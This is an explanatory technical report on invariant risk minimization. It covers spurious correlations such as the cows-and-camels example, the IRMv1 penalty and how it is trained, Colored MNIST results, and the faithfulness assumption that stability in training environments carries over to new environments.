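# Invariant risk minimization and its faithfulness assumption

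## Spurious correlations, environments and the idea of an invariant predictor

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a machine learning method for data from several sources, such as photographs from different countries or measurements from different laboratories. It trains a predictor to rely on relations between input and label that are the same in every source, and to ignore those that vary. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method as a way to build predictors that keep working when conditions change. IRM assumes that a relation that holds across the training sources will also hold wherever else the predictor has to work. For convenience, this report calls this the faithfulness assumption. It is different from causal faithfulness, which is used in causal discovery, the search for causal structure in data. Causal faithfulness assumes that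 variables are statistically independent, outright or given other variables, only where the causal structure implies it.

The wider problem is called out-of-distribution generalization. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, explains it with a translation program that learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents are an in-distribution test, because they come from the same process as the training texts. Requests from ordinary users, which are more colloquial and differ in length, are an out-of-distribution test. A learner must assume something about how the two kinds of text are related, because it can't learn from training data that has no connection to the test data.

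### Cows, camels and the shuffled pile

The usual illustration of a spurious correlation is a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low error on these photographs but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label can change somewhere the predictor has to work.

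The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. They then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife, at twenty sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten of the sites misclassified 19% of new images from those sites and 41% of images from unfamiliar sites. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removed most of the background, reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at unfamiliar sites was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones.

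Those models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of modern vision models on photographs of objects in usual and unusual combinations. Every family did worse on the unusual combinations, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested fifteen models that answer questions about images on 124 kinds of spurious correlation, and the best model answered 37.1% of questions correctly. The benchmark started from questions that a strong model had already failed, so this figure is poor evidence of how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

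Ordinary training gives a network no reason to avoid using the landscape as a clue. A loss function assigns a number to each mistake, and the risk of a predictor is its average loss over the distribution that the examples come from. That distribution is unknown, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimises the average loss on the available examples instead. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) stresses that ERM's guarantees require all examples, past and future, to come independently from the same distribution. If they do, grass is a good clue to cows and a predictor should use it.

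Grass may also be an easier clue to use than the animal itself. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) represents the cows and camels example with a small numerical model. The label depends on the animal alone, but the numbers that encode the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that encode the background. A linear classifier therefore needs large weights to reach zero error from the animal, while standard training procedures tend to find solutions with small weights.

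Differences between data sources are the evidence that the landscape is a spurious cue. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows in the first country and 90% in the second stand on green pasture. The link between cow and green is strong in both countries, but its strength differs. If we pool two equally large sets and shuffle them, we see only a single figure of 85%, and nothing in the pooled data distinguishes it from a fixed fact about cows.

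This kind of shuffling is routine, but Arjovsky and colleagues remark that it is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The NIST handwriting collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular set of digit images drawn from it, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This suits ERM but discards information about what stays the same from writer to writer.

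### Environments and interventions

IRM therefore keeps the piles apart. Each pile comes from an environment: one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution P(Xᵉ, Yᵉ) of inputs X and labels Y. An environment can be a place, a period, an instrument or a deliberate experiment. The variables are the same in all of them and only the distribution differs. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its average loss there:

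Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)], where ℓ is the loss function.

The training environments are the ones that supplied data. The target environments are all those in which the predictor must work, the training ones included. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries and a predictor meant for every country in the world. The quantity to keep small is the worst-case risk,

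max Rᵉ(f), with e ranging over all target environments,

so that a predictor gets no credit for doing splendidly in nine countries if it collapses in a tenth. The obvious difficulty is that the maximum runs over places nobody has visited. Something has to say what those places may be like.

Arjovsky and colleagues use causal modelling to describe how environments arise. A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and its own noise term: Xᵢ ← fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Nᵢ). The arrow marks a one-way assignment from causes to effect. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, for example by fixing a variable's value or making its noise larger, and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new environment.

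The target environments are then all those that valid interventions can produce. An intervention is valid if it creates no causal loops, leaves the expected value of the label Y given its parents (its direct causes) unchanged, and keeps the variance of Y given its parents within a finite range. Interventions may otherwise change the inputs freely. This class is deliberately very large, and the paper even includes switching off the Sun as an example.

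### Three variables, three regressions

The central example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* has just three variables:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y by least squares from two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The regression can use X₁, X₂, or both.

| Regression of Y on | Coefficient | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
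|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| both: weight on X₁ | 1/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| both: weight on X₂ | σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The coefficient for X₁ alone is 1 because Y is X₁ plus noise independent of X₁. For X₂ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of X₂ and Y, which is 2σ², divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2σ² + 1. With both inputs, X₁ is known, so only the noise in Y has to be estimated. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals that noise plus a disturbance of variance 1, so the best estimate of the noise is σ²/(σ² + 1) times the difference. Adding this estimate to X₁ gives the two weights in the table.

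Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments, but choosing by training error would favor the regression on both inputs. The regression on X₁ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the regression on both inputs has an error below 1 in each because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y.

The advantage of X₁ appears in other target environments, such as one where an intervention replaces the equation for X₂ with X₂ ← 1,000,000. A rule that gives X₂ any weight then misses by roughly that weight times a million. Since interventions can make X₂ arbitrarily large, the worst-case risk of such a rule is infinite. By the same reasoning, interventions on X₁ rule out every coefficient on X₁ other than 1. The only linear rule with finite worst-case risk is therefore Ŷ = 1·X₁ + 0·X₂, which also describes how Y is caused. Its only error is the noise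 in Y, which is bounded.

Several familiar methods fail to find this rule. ERM trained on equal amounts of data from the two environments fits the same predictor as it would if σ² were 15. It gives X₂ a weight of 15/16 and X₁ a weight of 1/16, so its prediction is off by more than 900,000 in the environment where X₂ is a million.

Worst-case training over the observed environments minimises the largest training risk, sometimes after subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk so that a noisy environment does not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In the example, every such average corresponds to a σ² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ is between 0.909 and 0.952. The method therefore protects against mixtures of the training environments, but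 the rule that still works in other environments is not the best rule for any such mixture.

Other methods, from domain adaptation, look for features whose distribution is the same in every environment. This requirement excludes X₁, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also excludes every other nonzero linear feature, because aX₁ + bX₂ has variance σ²((a + b)² + b²) + b², which stays constant as σ² changes only if a and b are both zero.

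Matching features across environments can do harm when the frequency of the labels changes. Suppose half the cases are positive in one environment and nine tenths in another. With matched features, a classifier must predict "positive" equally often in both, so one that is always right in the first environment must be wrong on at least 40% of cases in the second. The paper puts the best possible accuracy at 20%, which looks like a mistake, since the arithmetic gives 60%. A classifier trained on the first environment without matching could have transferred to the second without trouble.

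### Why a causal relation should stay put

The coefficient on X₁ is stable because of how the example defines its environments. We can expect something similar in the real world because causal mechanisms seem to be separate from one another. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The joint distributions differ because the two countries have different mixes of high and low stations. The physics that makes high places cold is the same in both countries, so the distribution of temperature given altitude should be similar. The distribution of altitude given temperature depends on how many stations are at each altitude, which differs between the countries. The general claim, which they call the principle of independent causal mechanisms, is that changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged.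 This is a plausible working hypothesis, but no theorem proves it.

The idea came from econometrics, where it was called "autonomy". Bühlmann credits the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognizing by 1943 that causal variables yield invariant relations. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) cites Herbert Simon as another source of the idea. His criterion for causal structure was that it stays the same when background conditions change.

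For decades, researchers inferred invariance from causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed this inference. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), searches for sets of variables whose relation to the target is the same in every environment and uses them to draw conclusions about causes. IRM follows ICP in reasoning from invariance to causes. But ICP needs a list of meaningful variables, whereas IRM is meant for data such as photographs, where the inputs are hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which causes anything of interest.

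### The invariant predictor in two forms

Because of the pixels, IRM divides a predictor in two. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" covers regression here as well.) The representation elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ across a set of environments if one and the same w is optimal on top of Φ in all of them:

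w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every environment e in the set, where the minimum is over all classifiers w̄.

The definition has an equivalent form that mentions no classifier. With squared error, or with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best possible prediction from a set of features is the conditional expectation of the label. One classifier can therefore be optimal everywhere exactly when

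E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. For the photographs, this means that an animal of a given shape is equally likely to be a cow whichever country the picture comes from. In the three-variable example, X₁ = 10 implies an expected Y of 10 in both training environments, while X₂ = 10 implies 9.52 in one and 9.76 in the other.

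The condition concerns only averages. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) distinguishes it from two related conditions. One requires the whole conditional distribution of the label to be the same in every environment, and the other requires the risk to be the same. The rule Ŷ = X₁ violates both, because its errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ICP requires the errors to have the same distribution in all environments, so it would reject this rule, but the rule counts as invariant under the definition in IRM.

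*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that invariance is always relative to a set of changes, since a model can be invariant under some changes and not under others. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across the full set of target environments if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of Y alone.

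Across a smaller set of environments, a predictor can be invariant but useless. A representation that sends every input to zero passes the invariance test in both training environments of the example, because Y averages zero in each, but it gives no information about Y. IRM therefore minimizes total training risk over the representations that elicit an invariant predictor across the training environments.

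## Training with IRM, step by step

Written as a formula, the problem that IRM sets is to

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The sum runs over the training environments. In the three-variable example, a representation that keeps both inputs makes the sum much smaller but breaks the constraint, because the best weights differ between the two environments.

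### Why the exact problem is hard

The constraint contains an optimisation problem, which makes this a bi-level problem. To check a single candidate Φ, we would have to train a classifier on it to the optimum in every environment and see whether one classifier is optimal in all of them. Gradient descent changes Φ thousands of times, and each change alters all the inner problems. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, add that bi-level problems are much harder when the inner problem has more than one solution. This happens easily in IRM. If one of the features in Φ is always zero, for example, every weight on it is equally good. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the method's four inventors, calls the problem computationally hard and non-convex in *Against All Likelihood*. In a non-convex problem, gradient descent can stop at a solution that is not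 the best.

Even an exact solution guarantees nothing about new environments without further assumptions. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that the original paper did not prove that solving the constrained problem minimises the worst-case risk, and they prove it under several conditions. For example, the training data must cover the full range of the inputs that matter, and Φ must have room for more features than there are such inputs. Every representation that is invariant in training must also be invariant in all target environments, which is a form of the faithfulness assumption. Their proof covers only exact solutions, which almost nobody computes in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constrained problem with a simpler one, IRMv1, which ordinary gradient descent can handle.

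### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The first step is to allow violations of the constraint and charge for them:

L(Φ, w) = Σ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ].

Here D measures how far w is from being the best classifier on Φ in environment e, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of this penalty. The choice of D matters because gradient descent works only if D changes smoothly with Φ and w.

Take a linear classifier and squared error. The best weights in environment e then have a formula:

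wᵉ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY],

where Φ is the column of features, E[ΦΦᵀ] holds the average products of the features with each other, and E[ΦY] holds their average products with the label. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and wᵉ. Arjovsky and colleagues use the three-variable example to show that this is a bad choice.

Let the representation be (X₁, cX₂), where c controls how much of X₂ is kept, and let w = (1, 0). The right answer is c = 0. Let α = σ²/(σ² + 1), the weight on X₂ in the regression on both inputs. When c is not zero, the best classifier has weights 1 − α and α/c, because it must undo the scaling by c. The penalty is the squared distance between this classifier and w, which is α²(1 + 1/c²) and grows without limit as c approaches zero. At exactly c = 0, the second feature vanishes, w is optimal, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is therefore discontinuous at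 c = 0, and gradient descent on it moves c away from zero everywhere else.

The paper also says that this penalty approaches zero when c is very large. This looks like a mistake, since its own formulas give a limit of α², or about 0.83 when σ² = 10, but it does not affect the argument. Strong regularisation of the inner regression does not solve the problem either.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, which divides by c. Multiplying both sides of the formula by E[ΦΦᵀ] removes it and gives the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which hold exactly when w is optimal. The new penalty is the amount by which w violates them:

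D(w, Φ, e) = ‖ E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY] ‖².

In the example, this equals c²σ⁴, a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0. The table compares the two penalties for σ² = 10.

| c | Squared distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Fixing the classifier at 1.0

Training could shrink the new penalty without making the model any more invariant. If we multiply every feature by 0.01 and every weight in w by 100, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000.

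Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. In principle, this loses no generality, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. We can rewrite any invariant pair of Φ and w with a different Φ and any nonzero w we choose. The task is then to find a representation for which the chosen w is optimal in every environment.

One permissible choice is w = (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature except the first. Φ might then as well output a single number, with w equal to 1.0. It seems odd that so trivial a classifier could detect anything, but for linear predictors the paper proves that it is enough. Let v be the weights of the whole predictor. Then v can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

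v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every environment e.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when we scale all predictions by the same factor. A linear predictor is therefore invariant exactly when rescaling it slightly would not lower the risk in any environment.

The three-variable example shows how this works. For a rule Ŷ = aX₁ + bX₂ the condition is

σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0.

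In a single environment, the rules that satisfy the condition form an ellipse, and the ordinary regression on both inputs lies on it. If the condition has to hold for two different values of σ², both b and the bracket must be zero. This leaves only the causal rule, a = 1 and b = 0, and the rule that always predicts zero, a = b = 0. IRM chooses the causal rule because its total training risk is 30, compared with 60 for the other.

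With more inputs, each environment still supplies only one such equation. A theorem discussed later in the report gives the number of environments that is enough in the linear case. The set of solutions can also consist of separate pieces, one of which contains the rule that always predicts zero, so the result depends on where training starts.

The last step extends the penalty beyond squared error. With squared error and w = 1.0, the violation of the normal equations is half the derivative of the risk with respect to w. Other losses have no normal equations, but they do have this derivative, and for any convex loss it is zero exactly when w = 1.0 is the best scalar. Its square is the penalty in IRMv1:

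minimise Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Φ is now the entire predictor, and Rᵉ(Φ) is its ordinary risk in environment e. The expression w·Φ is the predictor's output multiplied by the number w, and ∇ with its subscript is the derivative with respect to w at w = 1.0. If the predictor has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them.

A two-class classifier outputs a logit, a score that a fixed function turns into a probability. Multiplying all logits by a number above 1 makes every prediction more confident. A positive derivative means that the predictions are too confident in an environment, and a negative one means that they are not confident enough. The penalty is zero when neither is true in any environment.

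This is a weaker test than the original constraint. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier in IRMv1 as only "approximately locally optimal" in each environment. Some predictors pass the test without being invariant, as a later section covers.

### The training loop

In code, the method adds a few lines to ordinary training:

```
w = 1.0                          # dummy classifier, never updated
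repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw a random batch from e and split it into halves A and B
        gA = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on A, with respect to w
        gB = the same derivative on B
        total = total + mean loss on the batch + λ · gA · gB
    change the parameters of Φ to reduce total
```

The number w exists only so that the program can take a derivative with respect to it. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, stress that w is not trained and that the penalty acts by changing the parameters of Φ. The program therefore has to differentiate an expression that already contains a derivative, which standard machine learning libraries can do.

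The split into two halves prevents a bias. A derivative computed on a small batch is a noisy estimate, and its square is too large on average by exactly the variance of the noise. The product of two independent estimates has the right average. It can be negative on a particular batch, which is harmless. Implementers still use this split. For example, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which applies IRM to the internal activity of language models, splits each environment's examples into even-numbered and odd-numbered ones and multiplies the two derivatives.

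### Choosing the weight λ

At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and IRMv1 is ERM. As λ grows without limit, IRMv1's solutions approach those of the constrained problem with a linear classifier, though they can do so slowly. In the three-variable example, the rule that minimises the IRMv1 objective gives X₂ a weight of 0.94 at λ = 0, 0.23 at λ = 1,000 and 0.055 at λ = 100,000. Near the causal rule, the smallest possible penalty grows only with the fourth power of the weight on X₂, so training penalises a small weight almost not at all. But with a weight of 0.055, the prediction would be off by about 55,000 in the environment where X₂ is a million. This helps to explain why published code uses very large values of λ. The sample program in the original paper weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

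A very large λ creates a different problem, because a predictor that ignores its input also has a penalty of zero. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives the formula for a predictor with a single adjustable strength β. Its penalty in environment e is (−cₑβ + qₑβ²)², where cₑ reflects how strongly the feature goes with the label and qₑ how sharply the loss curves. The penalty is zero at β = cₑ/qₑ, the best strength for that environment, and also at β = 0. Even if the feature is perfectly stable, so that c and q are the same everywhere, a hump separates the two zeros, and it gets higher as λ increases. Gradient descent that starts at zero with a very large λ never crosses the hump and stops at about β = 1/(2λc), which is almost zero.

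This is plausibly why λ usually starts small and is raised later. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the original code's search over settings keeps λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps, after which λ jumps to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) tried various timings for the jump on Colored MNIST, the image task described below, and found that the original program worked only when the jump came after roughly 200 to 300 steps. With batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, IRM worked consistently and did not need the jump.

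A larger λ can also reduce accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an actor's name inserted at a rate of 5%. Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The name matched the verdict every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. With ERM, accuracy fell from 75.9% on unaltered reviews to 57.4% on reviews with a misleading name. With IRMv1 at λ = 100, it fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, so the model relied much less on the names but was worse on unaltered reviews. On all test reviews together, λ = 10 scored 74.5%, ERM 73.9% and λ = 100 only 70.4%. The best λ therefore depends on how often misleading names will appear, which cannot be determined from the training data.

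### The first evidence: synthetic regression

Arjovsky and colleagues supported the method with two experiments in 2019. One was a larger version of the three-variable example, with ten numbers in place of X₁ and ten in place of X₂. The three training environments had noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5. The experiment had eight versions, which differed in three ways: whether a hidden variable influenced the causes, the label and the effects; whether the inputs were scrambled together, so that no single input was purely a cause or purely an effect; and whether the environment changed the noise in Y or the noise in X₂.

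A good method should recover the true weights on the causes and put no weight on the effects. Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRM did this more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions, with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's in most of them. ICP rejected most inputs, so it rarely identified an effect as a cause but missed many of the real causes.

The data came from linear equations with a stable causal rule, which is the situation IRM was designed for. The result shows that the method still works in that situation despite the approximations in IRMv1, but it is weak evidence about how the method would perform on photographs or text.

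### The first evidence: Colored MNIST

The other experiment became the standard test of IRM. It uses the handwritten digits of MNIST and asks for a yes-or-no label instead of the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues built each environment in three steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
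3. Flip the final label with probability pᵉ to get a colour code, and print the digit in red if the code is 1 and in green if it is 0.

The colour flip rate pᵉ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Because of the label noise, a classifier that identifies every digit correctly from its shape still predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label on 80% of images in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so it predicts the label better than shape does in training. In the test environment, colour matches the label on only 10% of images, so a classifier that relies on it does much worse than chance.

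The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relied mainly on colour. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that colour alone can achieve on average, so the network had probably memorised some of the noisy labels as well. IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test. The greyscale model is an oracle because someone who already knew that colour was the problem removed it by hand. IRM came within about six points of the oracle's test accuracy without using that knowledge.

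The network trained with IRM still relied partly on colour, since its accuracy was four points lower in the test environment than in training. Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by comparing how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's score. These frequencies matched much more closely across the three environments for IRM than for ERM, but they still differed at extreme scores. The authors suspect there were too few images with such scores to correct the difference.

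IRM could succeed here because the two training flip rates differed. For a predictor that uses only colour, 85% confidence is right for the pooled data. But that is too confident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, and not confident enough in the one where it is right 90% of the time. The derivative is 0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, so the penalty totals about 0.015. If both flip rates had been 0.15, the pooled data would have looked the same, but both derivatives would have been zero, and IRM would not have penalised this predictor for relying on colour.

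The same figures show why λ had to be large. Added over the two environments, the training risk of the colour rule is 0.28 lower than the shape rule's. The penalty is only 0.015, so λ must exceed about 19 before the shape rule has the lower total. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings of the published run, which came from a random search over 50 trials. λ was far above that threshold, at about 91,257 after 190 warm-up steps, and each batch held 25,000 images, half of the data set. A later section discusses how to choose such settings without consulting the test environment.

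Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a form of domain adaptation could in principle have done as well as IRM in this experiment. It matches the distribution of features separately within each label, which happens to work on Colored MNIST because the mix of digits and labels is the same in all environments.

### Later runs

Other researchers confirmed IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST, but their results varied more. When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, IRM averaged 62.75% accuracy in the test environment, against 10.45% for ERM. The standard deviation over ten runs was 9.59 points, almost four times the original figure, so a single run is weak evidence of how well IRM works. Most later work copied the original practice of computing each training step on all the data. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,000 images instead, which raised IRMv1's accuracy from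 67.13% to 68.33%, averaged over test environments with different colour flip rates.

Evidence from more realistic data was weaker, and Lopez-Paz now describes the empirical case for IRM over ERM as limited. The method can still work well when researchers build the environments for it. Grunenwald and colleagues planted misleading cues in three collections of text, in three ways, and reversed the cues in the test data. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse than ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set. The gains somewhat overstate IRMv1's advantage, because the team chose λ by its accuracy on the reversed cues. The team also varied how much the strength of the cue differed between the two training environments. A small difference was often enough for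 IRMv1 to start discarding the cue, and larger differences tended to help more. With no difference, IRMv1 performed like ERM.

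## The faithfulness assumption: what stability in training is taken to show

IRM tests for invariance in the training environments, but the predictor has to work in the target environments. To state what connects the two, let I(E) be the set of all predictors that are invariant across a set of environments E. The faithfulness assumption is then

I(training environments) = I(target environments).

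*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* calls this equality "an implicit premise of the IRM framework".

Half of the equality is always true. The training environments are themselves target environments, so a predictor that is invariant across all target environments is also invariant across the training ones, and the set on the right lies inside the set on the left. With enough data, IRM's test never rejects a predictor that is invariant everywhere, but it may accept one that is invariant only in training. Adding a training environment can remove predictors from the accepted set but can never add any.

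ICP handles the same ambiguity by returning only the variables that all accepted sets share. Peters and colleagues note that if all environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every set of variables passes the invariance test. The empty set is then among the accepted sets, so ICP returns no variables. IRM instead picks the accepted predictor with the lowest training risk. A spurious feature usually lowers that risk because it carries extra information about the label, so on the same data IRM usually picks a predictor that relies on it.

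ICP's guarantee relies only on the half of the equality that is always true, that a real invariance also appears in training. Let S* be the true set of causes. ICP returns the intersection of all accepted sets, so its output lies inside S* whenever the test accepts S*, which happens at least 95% of the time for a test with a 5% error rate. Peters and colleagues therefore don't need causal faithfulness for this guarantee. IRM has to produce a working predictor, and a short list of safe variables isn't enough for that, so it also needs the other half, that an invariance found in training is real.

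That other half can't hold for every choice of target environments, because adding a single unrelated environment to the target set is enough to make it false. The assumption is about how the training and target environments are related, and the training data cover only the training environments.

### What the inventors of IRM said

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor has low error everywhere if it has low error in training and is invariant across all target environments. They therefore ask when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. They do not use the word "faithfulness" in the main text of their paper.

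To infer invariance across all environments from invariance across the training environments, "Invariant Risk Minimization" requires "sufficient diversity" among the training environments and an underlying invariance that all of them satisfy. Two random halves of one data set are not diverse, because both follow the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can produce diversity, but it may also create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find.

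For linear predictors, "Invariant Risk Minimization" turns diversity into an exact mathematical condition, which a later section explains. Arjovsky et al. hoped to do the same for nonlinear predictors, with each new environment removing some of the remaining wrong solutions, but they could not formulate a suitable condition and prove that it almost always holds. The paper therefore leaves the assumption unproved for neural networks, the models for which it proposed IRM.

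### The environment as a variable in the causal graph

Causal faithfulness is a narrower assumption than IRM's, and comparing the two shows what IRM adds. We add a variable E to the causal graph, whose value is the name of the environment, and draw an arrow from E to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. According to Lopez-Paz, with cross-entropy and no restriction on the classifier, IRM requires that Y be independent of E given Φ(X). This means that once we know an example's features, also knowing its environment doesn't help us predict its label.

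Take the three-variable example again, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose for simplicity that the noise in Y is the same everywhere, so that E has no arrow to Y, and that the environments change both X₁ and the way X₂ arises from Y. The graph is then

E → X₁ → Y → X₂ ← E

with E written twice to keep it on one line. Two routes connect E and Y. The route through X₁ follows the arrows, and knowing X₁ blocks it. On the route through X₂, two arrows meet head to head. Such a meeting point blocks a route until we learn its value, which opens it. A high X₂ may come from a high Y or from an environment that pushes X₂ up, so once we know X₂, the name of the environment changes our estimate of Y.

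The graph separates E from Y when every route between them is blocked. Knowing X₁ alone blocks every route, but knowing X₂, with or without X₁, does not. Under a standard assumption called the causal Markov condition, separation in the graph implies independence in the data, so predictions from X₁ are stable. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption that variables are independent in the data only where the graph separates them. If predictions from X₁ and X₂ together were stable, we could conclude from causal faithfulness that E has no arrow to X₂.

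### Cancellation

Stability can mislead because several changes happen to cancel. Suppose that the landscape in a photograph depends on the animal, and that two countries differ in three respects:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that show a cow | 50% | 66% |
| Cows on green land | 90% | 95.5% |
| Camels on green land | 10% | 20.6% |
| Green photographs that show a cow | 90% | 90% |
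| Beige photographs that show a cow | 10% | 10% |

E has arrows to both the animal and the landscape, yet the landscape predicts the animal equally well in both countries. This violates causal faithfulness because E and the animal are independent given the landscape, despite the direct arrow between them.

The usual defence of causal faithfulness is that such cancellations need exact values. If camels in country B stood on green land 25% of the time, the last two rows would no longer match, and a third country would almost certainly break the pattern too. This defence is weaker for IRM than for a method that tests a fixed list of variables, because IRM searches over representations and can combine several unstable features so that their changes offset each other. A later section covers how many environments are needed to prevent this in a linear model.

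### A mechanism that no training environment touched

Stability can also mislead when nothing cancels. Suppose that the training environments change X₁ but never change the way X₂ arises from Y. The training graph is then

E → X₁ → Y → X₂

and knowing X₁ blocks the only route between E and Y. Knowing X₂ as well does not open another. The predictor that uses both inputs is therefore invariant across the training environments, and it has a lower risk than the one that uses X₁ alone, so IRM chooses it.

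Causal faithfulness holds here. The independence in the data reflects a real separation in the graph, so it is correct to conclude that E has no arrow to X₂ in the training environments. The problem arises when a target environment changes how X₂ is generated. The deployment graph then has an arrow from E to X₂, but the predictor was built for a graph without one.

The faithfulness assumption in IRM thus requires something that causal faithfulness does not cover, namely that any relation the predictor uses that is stable across the training environments is also stable in the target environments. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with a core feature that determines the label in every environment and a shortcut feature that agrees with the label with probability pₑ in environment e. If pₑ is the same in all training environments, the data do not show that the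 shortcut is unstable. Zhao treats data collection as part of the theorem because the environments have to vary the spurious factor while preserving the core mechanism.

A better algorithm can't make up for the missing variation. Zhao proves a related impossibility result for inputs that never occur in training. Two target problems can agree on all the training data but require opposite answers on those inputs, so a learner that sees only the training data must get at least one of the problems wrong.

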